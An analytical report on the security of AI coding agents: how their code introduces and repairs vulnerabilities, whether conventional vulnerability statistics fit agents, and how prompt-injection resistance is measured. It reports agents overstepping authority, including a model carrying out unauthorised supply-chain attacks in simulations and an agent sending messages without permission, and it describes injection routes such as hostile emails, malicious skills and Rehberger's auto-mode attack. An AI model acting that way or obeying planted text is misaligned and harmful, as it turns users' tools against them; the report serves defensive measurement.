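The evidence on how agents' code is reviewed is patchy. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub repositories received no explicit review. In Kraishan's data, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 reviews from people, while Claude Code's typically waited 12.6 hours for their first one, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The length of Claude Code's pull requests is a plausible reason for the longer wait.

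SWE-chat users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, and almost as often when vibe coding. However, a user can complain that a button doesn't work without having read any code, and a missing permission check seldom produces a visible fault. The agents stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

None of these studies measures the third factor in the formula, the share of security flaws that reviewers miss, so the claim that agents are increasing the number of flaws that reach users is an inference. It seems reasonable, because output has grown so fast that the flaw rate would have to fall steeply to offset that growth, and no study here shows a fall of that size for serious flaws.

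### Tracing public vulnerabilities to agents

Another approach is to start with known vulnerabilities and ask who wrote them. Georgia Tech's SSLab has done this since May 2025 and publishes the results on its *Vibe Security Radar* website.

The Radar collects advisories from public databases and finds the commit that fixed each flaw. It then traces the project's history back to the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, the case becomes a candidate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, AI agents then examine the repository to judge whether the AI-written code contributed to the flaw.

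By 20 March 2026 the group had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that this count is a lower bound, because the other cases are those in which the group couldn't detect AI. Dividing the two numbers gives 0.17%, but this is not the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes.

The Radar can miss flaws that AI introduced for several reasons. Developers can delete the signatures that AI tools leave, and Copilot's suggestions inside an editor never leave any. Many flaws get no advisory at all. Only 24% of the advisories that the Radar scanned came with a fix, which it needs to start tracing a flaw. OpenClaw, for example, had more than 300 advisories at the time. Zhao says that its developers relied heavily on AI, but they had removed most of the traces, and he could confirm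 only about 20 cases.

Zhao estimates the true number at five to ten times the count, or 400 to 700 cases. He extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, so the estimate would be too high if few other projects remove signatures as thoroughly. Claude Code appears most often in the list, but it also signs its work most consistently, so the list doesn't show which tool writes the worst code.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that March alone exceeded the total for 2025. Advisories of every kind were also increasing, so more AI-written code may not fully explain the rise. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 advisories that GitHub had reviewed between January and late September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years.

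The Radar shows that agents have written vulnerabilities, some of them critical, that ended up in real software. It can't show whether people would have written fewer, because it doesn't count code in which nobody found a flaw.

### When agents write the software that controls agents

Some of the code that agents write is part of a harness. A flaw in that code can weaken the controls on every agent that uses the harness.

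Of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on the Radar's page in late March 2026, five were in OpenClaw, and the group traced all five to commits with Claude Code's signature. In one, the code for the chat service Feishu accepted a sender's display name as proof of identity, a mistake OpenClaw's developers had also made for many other chat services. In another, an empty list of permitted users let everyone in. In a third, when OpenClaw copied media files into its sandbox, a planted link could make it overwrite files elsewhere on the machine.

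So agents have written faulty permission checks and sandbox code for other agents to run under. The cause is less certain. The model may be prone to the display-name mistake, or it may have copied the mistake from surrounding code written by people or earlier agents, since an agent that follows a project's conventions will also follow the bad ones.

Mistakes in instruction files spread differently, because later agents follow the text as instructions. Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for Claude in no projects in December 2024 and in 21,078 by April 2026. They didn't determine how many of these files an agent had written. Segal and colleagues found 21 advisories that cited a commit, usually the fix, that had also added instructions or settings for an agent. A reviewer who approves such a commit as an urgent fix also approves text that will guide agents' later work.

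In experiments with PRECEPT, notes that an agent wrote into its instruction file reduced the flaws in code from later sessions. A mistaken note could presumably increase them, but the researchers didn't test this. They also assumed that no attacker could tamper with the tasks or test results from which the agent learned, which a public repository can't guarantee.

Zhao also worries that millions of developers who use the same models will produce the same bugs. Shared bugs are much easier to exploit than the same number of different ones. If 1,000 projects each have a different serious flaw, an attacker has to discover 1,000 flaws, but if they all have the same one, the attacker only needs to find it once and can then search for the pattern in the other projects.

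For now this is mostly an inference. In the PRECEPT study, three different agents running on one model repeated their flaws at similar rates, between 24.8% and 29.2%, as one would expect if the weakness came from the model. But the researchers had picked tasks on which all three failed. Kraishan's results also suggest that flaws vary by product, since apparent passwords or keys appeared in 0.5% of pull requests from Codex and from Cursor, and in 3.3% of those from Claude Code. Neither study looked for the same flaw across unrelated projects, which would test the inference directly.

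If shared weaknesses are common, they also make one agent's review of another's work less useful, because a reviewer running on the same model may overlook the same things. A reviewer running on a different model would probably help. Giving the agent a failing security test would be more reliable, because the agents in the PRECEPT study could usually repair a flaw once a test had exposed it.

### Agents in security fixes

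Agents also repair vulnerabilities, including ones that people wrote. Segal and colleagues searched for signs of agents in the commits cited by GitHub's reviewed advisories and found them in 469 cases. The share of advisories with these signs rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September. Developers credited Claude more often than any other tool.

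These are minimum figures for the usual reasons, although the signatures can also cause overcounting. The researchers removed 29 advisories because a co-author named Devin was a person, not the AI coding agent.

Developers don't seem to reserve agents for minor problems. About 53% of these advisories were of high or critical severity, compared with 50% of other advisories from the same months. The types of flaw differed more. Missing authentication was more than twice as common as in the other advisories, while cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code, was half as common. These differences may only reflect which projects adopted agents early.

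The study doesn't test whether the repairs worked. A cited commit may also be something other than the fix, such as a test or a release. At most, the figures show that agents now take part in a noticeable and growing share of security repairs.

Vendors are promoting AI as a way to find security flaws. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Claude Code Security, a tool that Anthropic released as a limited preview in February 2026 to search whole codebases for vulnerabilities. Such tools could eventually reduce flaws in old code as well as new, and the comparisons of newly written code would not capture the improvement in old code.

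SWE-chat gives some idea of whether agents add more security problems than they remove in everyday work, where most people aren't looking for vulnerabilities. Per 1,000 added lines, vibe-coded commits, in which agents wrote the code alone, introduced 0.47 Semgrep warnings and removed 0.08, a net increase of 0.39. Human-only commits introduced 0.12 and removed 0.04, a net increase of 0.08. Commits written by people and agents together removed as many warnings as vibe-coded ones but introduced far fewer, for a net increase of 0.07.

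## Do security statistics from conventional software apply to agents?

Warnings per thousand lines describe the code that agents write. Companies that use agents also want figures for the agents themselves, so they borrow the statistics they already keep for browsers, servers and operating systems. These cover how many flaws a program has for its size, how severe they are, how many of them attackers exploit and how soon, and how quickly people find and fix them.

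Security statistics for conventional software treat a flaw as a fault in one version of a program that someone can find, record and remove. Most harness flaws fit that description, but a model's tendency to follow planted instructions doesn't, because there is no faulty line of code to remove and the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next.

| Measure | Harness | Model | Deployed agent |
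|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability density | Usable under fixed counting rules | No meaningful unit of size | Omits injection, settings and add-ons |
| Discovery over time | Weak while the code changes fast | No fixed stock of flaws to run out | A new model can open new attacks on old code |
| CVSS severity | Works for one flaw in a stated set-up | No metric for how often an attack works | Depends on permissions and on who can reach the agent |
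| Exploited share and speed | Measurable, with few cases so far | Most injections have no CVE to count | Records miss an unknown share of attacks |
| Time to patch | Works | Retraining changes a rate but removes no fault | A fully patched agent can still follow a planted instruction |

### Flaws per thousand lines

Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray set out the density measure in *Measuring, Analyzing and Predicting Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2007):

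known vulnerability density = known vulnerabilities ÷ thousands of lines of code

One study of Windows and Red Hat Linux releases found around 0.01 or fewer known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Comparing two programs by this measure assumes that the chances for error grow in proportion to a program's length, and that people have searched both programs equally hard. The first assumption is reasonable for an agent's harness, the code that runs the model and its tools. But a model's size is its number of parameters, the learned values that determine its output, and nobody can identify which ones are faulty.

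OpenClaw has enough public data for a worked example. Octokraft's *OpenClaw Scores a C. The Most-Starred Project on GitHub Has Real Problems* (2026) counts 1.1 million lines on 15 March 2026. Octokraft, which sells code analysis, also counts 480,598 lines of tests but doesn't make clear whether the 1.1 million includes them. The advisory waves that Suwansathit and colleagues describe total 223 advisories by 28 February and 470 by 15 April, the nearest dates before and after the line count.

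| Lines counted | Density with 223 advisories | Density with 470 advisories |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 619,000, if the total includes tests and one removes them | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The estimate is therefore 0.2 to 0.8 flaws per thousand lines. A second count, in Brakalo's *How OpenClaw Scaled to 1M Lines Of Vibe Code In 3 Months*, is almost one million lines and would hardly change the estimate.

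What one counts as a flaw matters much more. Octokraft mentions eight CVEs in OpenClaw's first six weeks of disclosures, which gives a density of 0.007. By that figure OpenClaw looks like an old Windows release, but by the advisory count it looks dozens of times worse. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same spread among public trackers. By April they listed over 100 advisories but only a little over ten CVEs, and some vendors' totals were larger still.

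The count also depends on what the maintainers consider intentional. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an automated scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings. The tool classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives plugins wide powers. Someone who considered that design unsafe would keep many of those findings.

The same trust model excludes prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a security boundary. If a researcher makes OpenClaw follow instructions in a hostile email, the project therefore might not publish an advisory. This is one reason so few of the advisories concern the context window.

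The number of flaws per line of code also leaves out unsafe settings, since a user who exposes her agent to the internet adds no code. Li and colleagues cite checks from late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, including over 15,000 that an attacker could take over using known methods. They also cite a final tally of 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace. Other people wrote those skills, so neither the flaw count nor the line count includes them.

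Finally, both the density and the advisory count depend on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. If the line count had stayed the same, the density would have risen about sixfold between mid-February and mid-April. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute part of the later growth to a broader community of researchers. The density also depends on which lines are counted. Octokraft reports that the project added 315,000 lines of tests after its first CVE. If the 1.1 million lines include them, those tests alone lowered the density by more than a quarter.

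A maintainer could still use density to track one harness over time, if the counting rules stayed the same and the search was similar each year. Ranking different agents by density would mostly show which ones had attracted more research.

### How discovery slows as code ages

In 2005, Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed a model of how the number of known vulnerabilities grows after a release:

dy/dt = A·y·(B − y)

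Here y is the number of flaws found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A is a constant fitted to the data. The result is an S-shaped curve. Discovery is slow while few people use the program, speeds up as it becomes popular, and slows again as the remaining flaws run out.

There is good evidence that the discovery of vulnerabilities can slow in stable code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years. They traced 62% of its 140 reported vulnerabilities to code that was there at the start, and found that people reported fewer of these old flaws as time passed.

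OpenClaw's advisories seem to follow the same pattern. Judging by their dates, about four appeared per day in the first wave, 12 or 13 in late February, and five from March to mid-April. Zhang and colleagues counted 602 by 15 May, which implies that the rate slowed further to about four a day.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that OpenClaw's flaws are running out. The model assumes a fixed stock of flaws, B, but OpenClaw's developers had merged over 11,000 pull requests by mid-March, so they were replacing the code while researchers searched it. Ozment and Schechter could separate old code from new, but nobody has published that separation for OpenClaw.

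The model also assumes that search effort changes smoothly, which no longer holds even for conventional software because of AI. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026), Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in the same month and credited AI discovery for the increase. Most of that software was old. A flattening curve may therefore only mean that one generation of tools has found all the flaws it can.

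For a model, B has no clear meaning, because attackers can reword an injection indefinitely. Vendors also replace models every few months, and test results for the old model apply only partly to the new one. A more capable model may also make a harness flaw exploitable for the first time, for instance by completing a long sequence of steps that its predecessor would have abandoned.

### Severity scores

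CVSS dates from 2005, when a US government advisory council introduced it to replace vendors' incompatible ratings. The organisation FIRST now maintains it. In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is:

- exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability
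- base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

An analyst scoring a vulnerability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) picks each value from a short list. Version 4.0 replaces the earlier formula with a lookup table and rates the effects on other systems separately, but it relies on similar judgments.

A CVSS v3 score assumes a known route of attack and a known effect. This works for a bug in a harness, but agents make it harder to decide whether an attack requires a user to do something. If the attacker needs no account, the attack is easy, and success gives full control, the score is 9.8 when no user has to act and 8.8 when one does. When a developer asks an agent to fix a test and the agent opens a hostile file on its own, either score is defensible.

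CVSS suits prompt injections much less well. It doesn't account for the chance that the model will follow the injected text, so an instruction that works once in fifty attempts may get the same score as one that always works. Hossain and colleagues point out that it also doesn't measure how easily text can redirect a model, or how much more dangerous a skill becomes when combined with others.

Two sets of suspicious marketplace skills averaged only 1.84 and 2.30 when scored with CVSS 4.0. The danger was that these skills would expose data or bring in outside code while running. A language model chose the values behind the scores, so a human analyst might have rated the skills higher. However, CVSS itself lacks some relevant metrics, and several groups have proposed agent-specific scores to fill the gap.

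A CVSS score describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely one is. This is true for all software, but people also read the score as a measure of risk. For example, the one-click flaw that let a link steal an OpenClaw user's access token scores 8.8, but Expel, a security monitoring company, lists its chance of exploitation within 30 days as 8%, using a separate forecasting system called EPSS.

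### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

*Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2020) estimates that attackers exploited only about 5% of the vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. Security teams use figures like this to decide which flaws can wait.

The main recent source is VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). VulnCheck, a security data company, keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities and added 495 to it in the first half of 2026. Its percentages aren't directly comparable to Expel's because they measure different things.

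| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: 1.4% | Flaws of any age, in any software, newly listed as exploited | All CVEs published in the same half-year |
| VulnCheck: 1.3% | 14 exploited flaws in any software | 1,061 flaws that AI helped to find |
| VulnCheck: 28 flaws | Exploited flaws in AI products | No total given |
| Expel: 4.2% | Flaws in AI products with some "exploit evidence" | Some 1,250 CVEs in AI products |

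The 1.4% is a ratio of two counts, each taken over a period of time. It isn't the share of this year's flaws that attackers have used, because 30% of the 495 exploited flaws had CVEs more than a year old. It also can't be compared with the older 5%, which comes from tracking flaws for years after publication.

VulnCheck takes the similarity of 1.3% and 1.4% as a sign that flaws found by AI are no more dangerous than others. That may be true, but with only 14 exploited cases, the underlying rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be between 0.8% and 2.2%, and attackers have had little time to use the newer discoveries. The 1.3% also covers flaws that AI found in products including Windows, the Linux kernel and OpenClaw, so it is not specific to agents.

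The 28 exploited flaws in AI products, about 6% of VulnCheck's additions, are more relevant to agents. The products named include OpenClaw, the model-running tool Ollama, and several platforms for building automated workflows, but not Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini CLI. In attacks on one platform, Langflow, intruders collected credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines, which are the usual aims of people who break into servers.

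VulnCheck gives no total number of AI-product flaws, so the 28 can't be turned into a rate. Dividing by Expel's 1,250 would give 2.2%, but the two companies cover different products and Expel's total includes flaws from earlier years.

Expel's own 4.2% is much too broad to compare with VulnCheck's 1.4%, because its evidence includes vendors' advisories, demonstration code and changes in EPSS forecasts as well as real attacks. For one OpenClaw flaw, the "exploitation confirmation" is a news story about flaws that the security company Cyera found and reported.

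Expel's table of ten products lists 33 flaws with exploit evidence out of 770, or 4.3%. Nine of the ten products have exactly three such flaws, which is also the number Expel chose to profile for each of them. The percentage may therefore reflect the article's format more than attackers' behavior.

Demonstration exploit code is an especially poor measure of attacks. In a separate report on 2025, VulnCheck found exploit code for 10,480 of that year's CVEs but added only about 420 of them to the list of exploited flaws. AI had generated much of the new code, and some of it didn't work.

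Even a well-defined share would miss many attacks on agents. VulnCheck puts deliberately vulnerable servers online and watches who attacks them. Nobody has an equivalent way to observe malicious skills, or text in a README that leads an agent on someone's laptop to send off a key. These attacks may leave no trace that the victim would recognise, and there may be no CVE to attach them to. The recorded share is therefore a reasonable statistic for harness flaws, but for agents as a whole it is a lower limit of unknown accuracy.

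### How soon exploitation follows

Time to exploitation is the number of days from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use. The median in VulnCheck's data fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This figure covers only exploited flaws, and it depends on when defenders noticed the exploitation. But the number of flaws that reached VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws within 31 days of publication was about 200, much as in 2024 and 2025.

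Rapid7's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) is more alarming, reporting a jump in newly exploited vulnerabilities from 8% to 40% in the second quarter. Rapid7 sells protection against such attacks. Its measure also differs from VulnCheck's, so their results don't directly conflict.

The finding in Rapid7's title may help explain why the well-known coding agents are missing from VulnCheck's list. Attackers had plenty of targets they could reach without anyone's help, whereas an attack on an agent on a laptop generally works only after the laptop's owner opens a malicious project. Attackers don't have to wait for anyone if an agent sorts public issues unattended, so exploitation rates from laptops would be a bad guide to that agent's risk.

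### When attacks become cheap

Exploitation rates depend on what attacks cost. Roughly speaking, an attacker will try a flaw when

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt

Suppose an attempt to exploit a flaw has a 5% chance of gaining something worth $10,000. The attempt is worth $500 on average, so nobody would pay a specialist $5,000 to make it, and attackers would ignore the flaw, as they do the large majority of flaws. If the cost drops to $200, the same flaw becomes worth exploiting.

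Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, show how far the cost of an attack may be falling. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

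The $168 isn't the full cost of breaking into a real company. It covers only computing, and a criminal would also have to avoid detection and turn the access into money. During the test, OpenAI's safeguards were off, no defenders were watching, and an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test also didn't include attacks on coding agents.

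Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the result on a simulated network doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he adds that the network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

However, only a small share of published flaws has been exploited so far. The number of exploited flaws rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. VulnCheck concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence. But the share fell only because the number of CVEs grew. If that number had stayed level, the same 495 exploited flaws would have raised the share from about 1.8% to 2%.

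VulnCheck's data ends in June, and the main AI bug-hunting systems arrived only in April and May, according to The Next Web, so the data covers only their first few months. AISI tested the two Astra models later still. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

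Some of the gap may last. Vendors find many of these flaws themselves and fix them before attackers learn of them, so easier discovery helps defenders too. Criminals may also be limited by how quickly they can profit from a break-in.

Open-weight models, which anyone can run without the vendor's safeguards, will partly determine how soon cheap attacks spread. In an earlier comparison, AISI found that these models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, though it warned that the gap might not hold for the latest advances. The low figures for early 2026 are good evidence about that period, but a company that used them to decide which flaws can wait in 2027 would be assuming that attackers' costs had stayed the same.

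### Time to patch

In *Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh traced security flaws from discovery to repair and found that intrusions often continued long after a fix was available. The period of exposure after disclosure has two parts:

exposure = days until the vendor releases a fix + days until the user installs it

The second part is often long. Verizon's 2026 breach report puts the median time to patch at 43 days, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year before. In VulnCheck's data, 39% of the exploited flaws were exploited before publication or within 31 days after it. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

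Both parts apply to a harness with their definitions unchanged. Octokraft says OpenClaw's developers fixed every CVE within days, and often within 24 hours, yet thousands of installations were still open to known attacks in late March. Companies may also not know they have something to patch. Expel checked whether three widely used vulnerability scanners could identify the flaws it had profiled, and coverage was 44% for both Claude and OpenClaw.

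Exposure to a conventional software vulnerability ends once everyone has installed the patch, but retraining a model only changes how often injections succeed, so some will still work after everyone has updated.

New models can also be safer in one respect and worse in another. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks in a test of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither result measures resistance to injection, but together they show why updating a model doesn't necessarily make it more secure. A company could also switch models without changing its harness code, and its time-to-patch record would not reflect the switch.

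### How much carries over

The best argument for applying conventional software statistics to agents is that most recorded agent flaws are familiar. A missing permission check can be located, fixed and dated regardless of who or what triggers it. Decades of experience with such flaws remain useful, and a company that ignored an unpatched harness because "agents are different" would make a serious mistake.

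This argument covers only recorded flaws, though, and the system that records them was built for flaws of that kind. The argument therefore can't show that such flaws cause most of the harm.

The strongest argument against applying these statistics to agents is that an agent's security can vary while its code stays the same. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 24% of 800 trials against a single agent and 86% of 800 trials against a group of seven. The second rate is about what one would expect if each of the seven had an independent 24% chance of failing. A count of flaws in OpenClaw's code would not predict either rate or the difference between them. Estimating such probabilities requires repeated trials under stated conditions, which conventional measures don't include.

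User reports help show where the weakness categories from conventional software apply to agents. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. It matched each problem to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weakness types, and found 521 instances of 59 types.

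| Category | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection of all kinds | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including add-ons | 61 | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

These are concerns people posted, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and one post could contribute several. The researchers also set out to give each problem a CWE label, so finding one doesn't prove that the catalogue is adequate. That depends on whether the label points to a repair.

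Conventional security categories often apply to agents. One user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Although the model's choices caused the loop, the failure fits the standard category of uncontrolled resource consumption, which still points to the right remedy, a spending limit in the harness. Exposed network services and plain-text passwords are equally conventional problems.

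Other labels describe the result but not its cause. For example, a user complained that OpenClaw had sent messages from personal accounts without permission. "Improper access control" is a fair description, but the harness may have lacked a check, or it may have correctly allowed an action that the model should not have chosen. An ordinary patch would fix only the missing check.

CWE labels fit prompt injection worst. The most common label in the injection category is improper input validation, which normally means failing to reject input that breaks a known rule, such as letters in a date field. A hostile email breaks no such rule. Akhond and colleagues therefore add six agent-specific mechanisms to the CWE labels, including outside text that acts as an instruction, tools with more power than the task needs, and add-ons that inherit the agent's authority. Each describes an interaction between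 the model and the software around it, which a list of faults in either one alone would miss.

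## How can an agent's resistance to attack be measured?

A tester has to run the model and its harness together, because counting flaws won't reveal how the two interact. The tester plants hostile material where the agent will come across it, assigns an ordinary task and records how often the attack succeeds. The resulting percentage is easy to misread because it depends on what the attacker could do, the number of attempts and what the tester counted as a success.

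### What a test has to specify

A test result applies to a model in a particular harness, with particular settings, doing a particular kind of task. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two conventional vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with a prompt injection, and this combined attack worked about half the time. Auditors who looked only at the code might have dismissed the two flaws, and a test of the model alone would not have covered them.

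Settings can change the result just as much. Claude Code's auto mode replaces approval prompts with an automatic check. The programmer Simon Willison describes tests in which an attack started a malicious program, Claude noticed and tried to stop it, and auto mode blocked the cleanup command. A test of the model alone would have recorded a recovery that the product prevented.

When two results differ, a tester also wants to know what caused the difference. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method for finding the cause, drawn from a study of 14 models. The method isolates one variable at a time and lets the attack adapt.

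A measurement should also state what access the attacker has. Someone who can only open a GitHub issue has less access than someone who wrote a skill that the agent loads. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence for agents, describes its attacker clearly. The attacker writes an add-on and any untrusted text that the agent reads, and changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. The attack succeeds if the agent discloses a secret or causes an irreversible effect that nobody requested.

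A program can check for that kind of win from what happened on the machine, such as whether a file changed or a key was sent elsewhere. Reading the agent's transcript is less reliable. In the skill-file experiment described earlier, the agents usually accepted the hostile command, but a separate check confirmed execution in only one run. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests attacks on agents doing long office tasks and uses deterministic checks instead of a judge's opinion.

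Finally, the tester has to measure how much useful work the agent completes, because an agent that refuses every task also resists every attack. In an extreme case reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks in one test than a rival defence called PIPETTE. But the agent using PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16% of the time, because the discarded documents often held data it needed. The model hardened with PIPETTE finished 65% of its tasks when not under attack, up from 62% before hardening.

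### Attack success rate

The basic measure is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Some testers instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two figures can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts in each of 50 scenarios, and 41 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 0.41%, but the share of scenarios with at least one success could be anywhere from 2%, if all 41 successes came from one scenario, to 82%, if each came from a different one.

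Combining different kinds of task causes a similar problem. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. In a constrained coding environment with no safeguards beyond the model itself, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards.

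Weighting the two settings equally would give a figure of about 39% after 200 attempts without safeguards, which is far from the figure for either setting. Adding more screen-control tasks would also raise the figure, even if the agent stayed the same.

Anyone who wants a figure for coding agents has to check what a benchmark contains. The most frequently quoted benchmark currently comes from Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the benchmark used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios, which covered coding, other tool use and graphical interfaces. The benchmark's headline rate averages all three categories.

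### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can open any number of GitHub issues needs only one of them to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence stops 99% of attempts (p = 1%) and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts (k = 100), the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

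Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probability that the next succeeds, which is seldom true of attacks on the same model. Comparing the formula with published results at several attempt counts shows how far off it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, and The Space Lab reports those for Opus 5. Both sets are from Gray Swan's tests.

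| Model and setting | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates attack success every time, and the gap is largest when the number of attempts is high. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose 100 scenarios have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every scenario has the same 1% rate, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If one scenario always breaks and the other 99 never do, even a thousand attempts at each will break only one. Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, and whenever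 scenarios differ, using their average rate in the formula overstates how many will eventually break.

That doesn't help someone whose own scenario is one where attacks always succeed. The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps drawing from the same stock of attacks. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first, and the formula can then greatly underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

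### What a score of zero can establish

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive search against their own defence on 30 targets and succeeded on none. The true success rate could still be as high as 10%. Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on, which gives an upper bound of 2.3%.

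The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) discusses a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario resemble each other, and if the ten runs of each scenario always came out the same way, the firm had only 72 independent results and the bound would be 4.2%.

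Statisticians handle the cases in between with an effective sample size:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs give as much information as about 131 independent runs, and the bound is 2.3%. ρ cannot be estimated from a test in which no attack succeeds.

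Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, designed an attack specifically for auto mode that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, a result that none of these bounds predicted. The attack contained no hostile instruction for a filter to find. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and the agent took reasonable steps that ended in running Rehberger's code, because it failed to keep downloaded files separate from the program it was writing.

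His sample was small, so the 60% to 80% estimate is rough, but a handful of successes is enough to show that the rate isn't zero. The firm's result may well have been accurate for the attacks it used, but a statistical bound covers only attacks drawn from the same pool as those tested, and a real attacker can use others. The result mattered to many people because Anthropic had made auto mode the default in mid-August, about two weeks before Heaton wrote.

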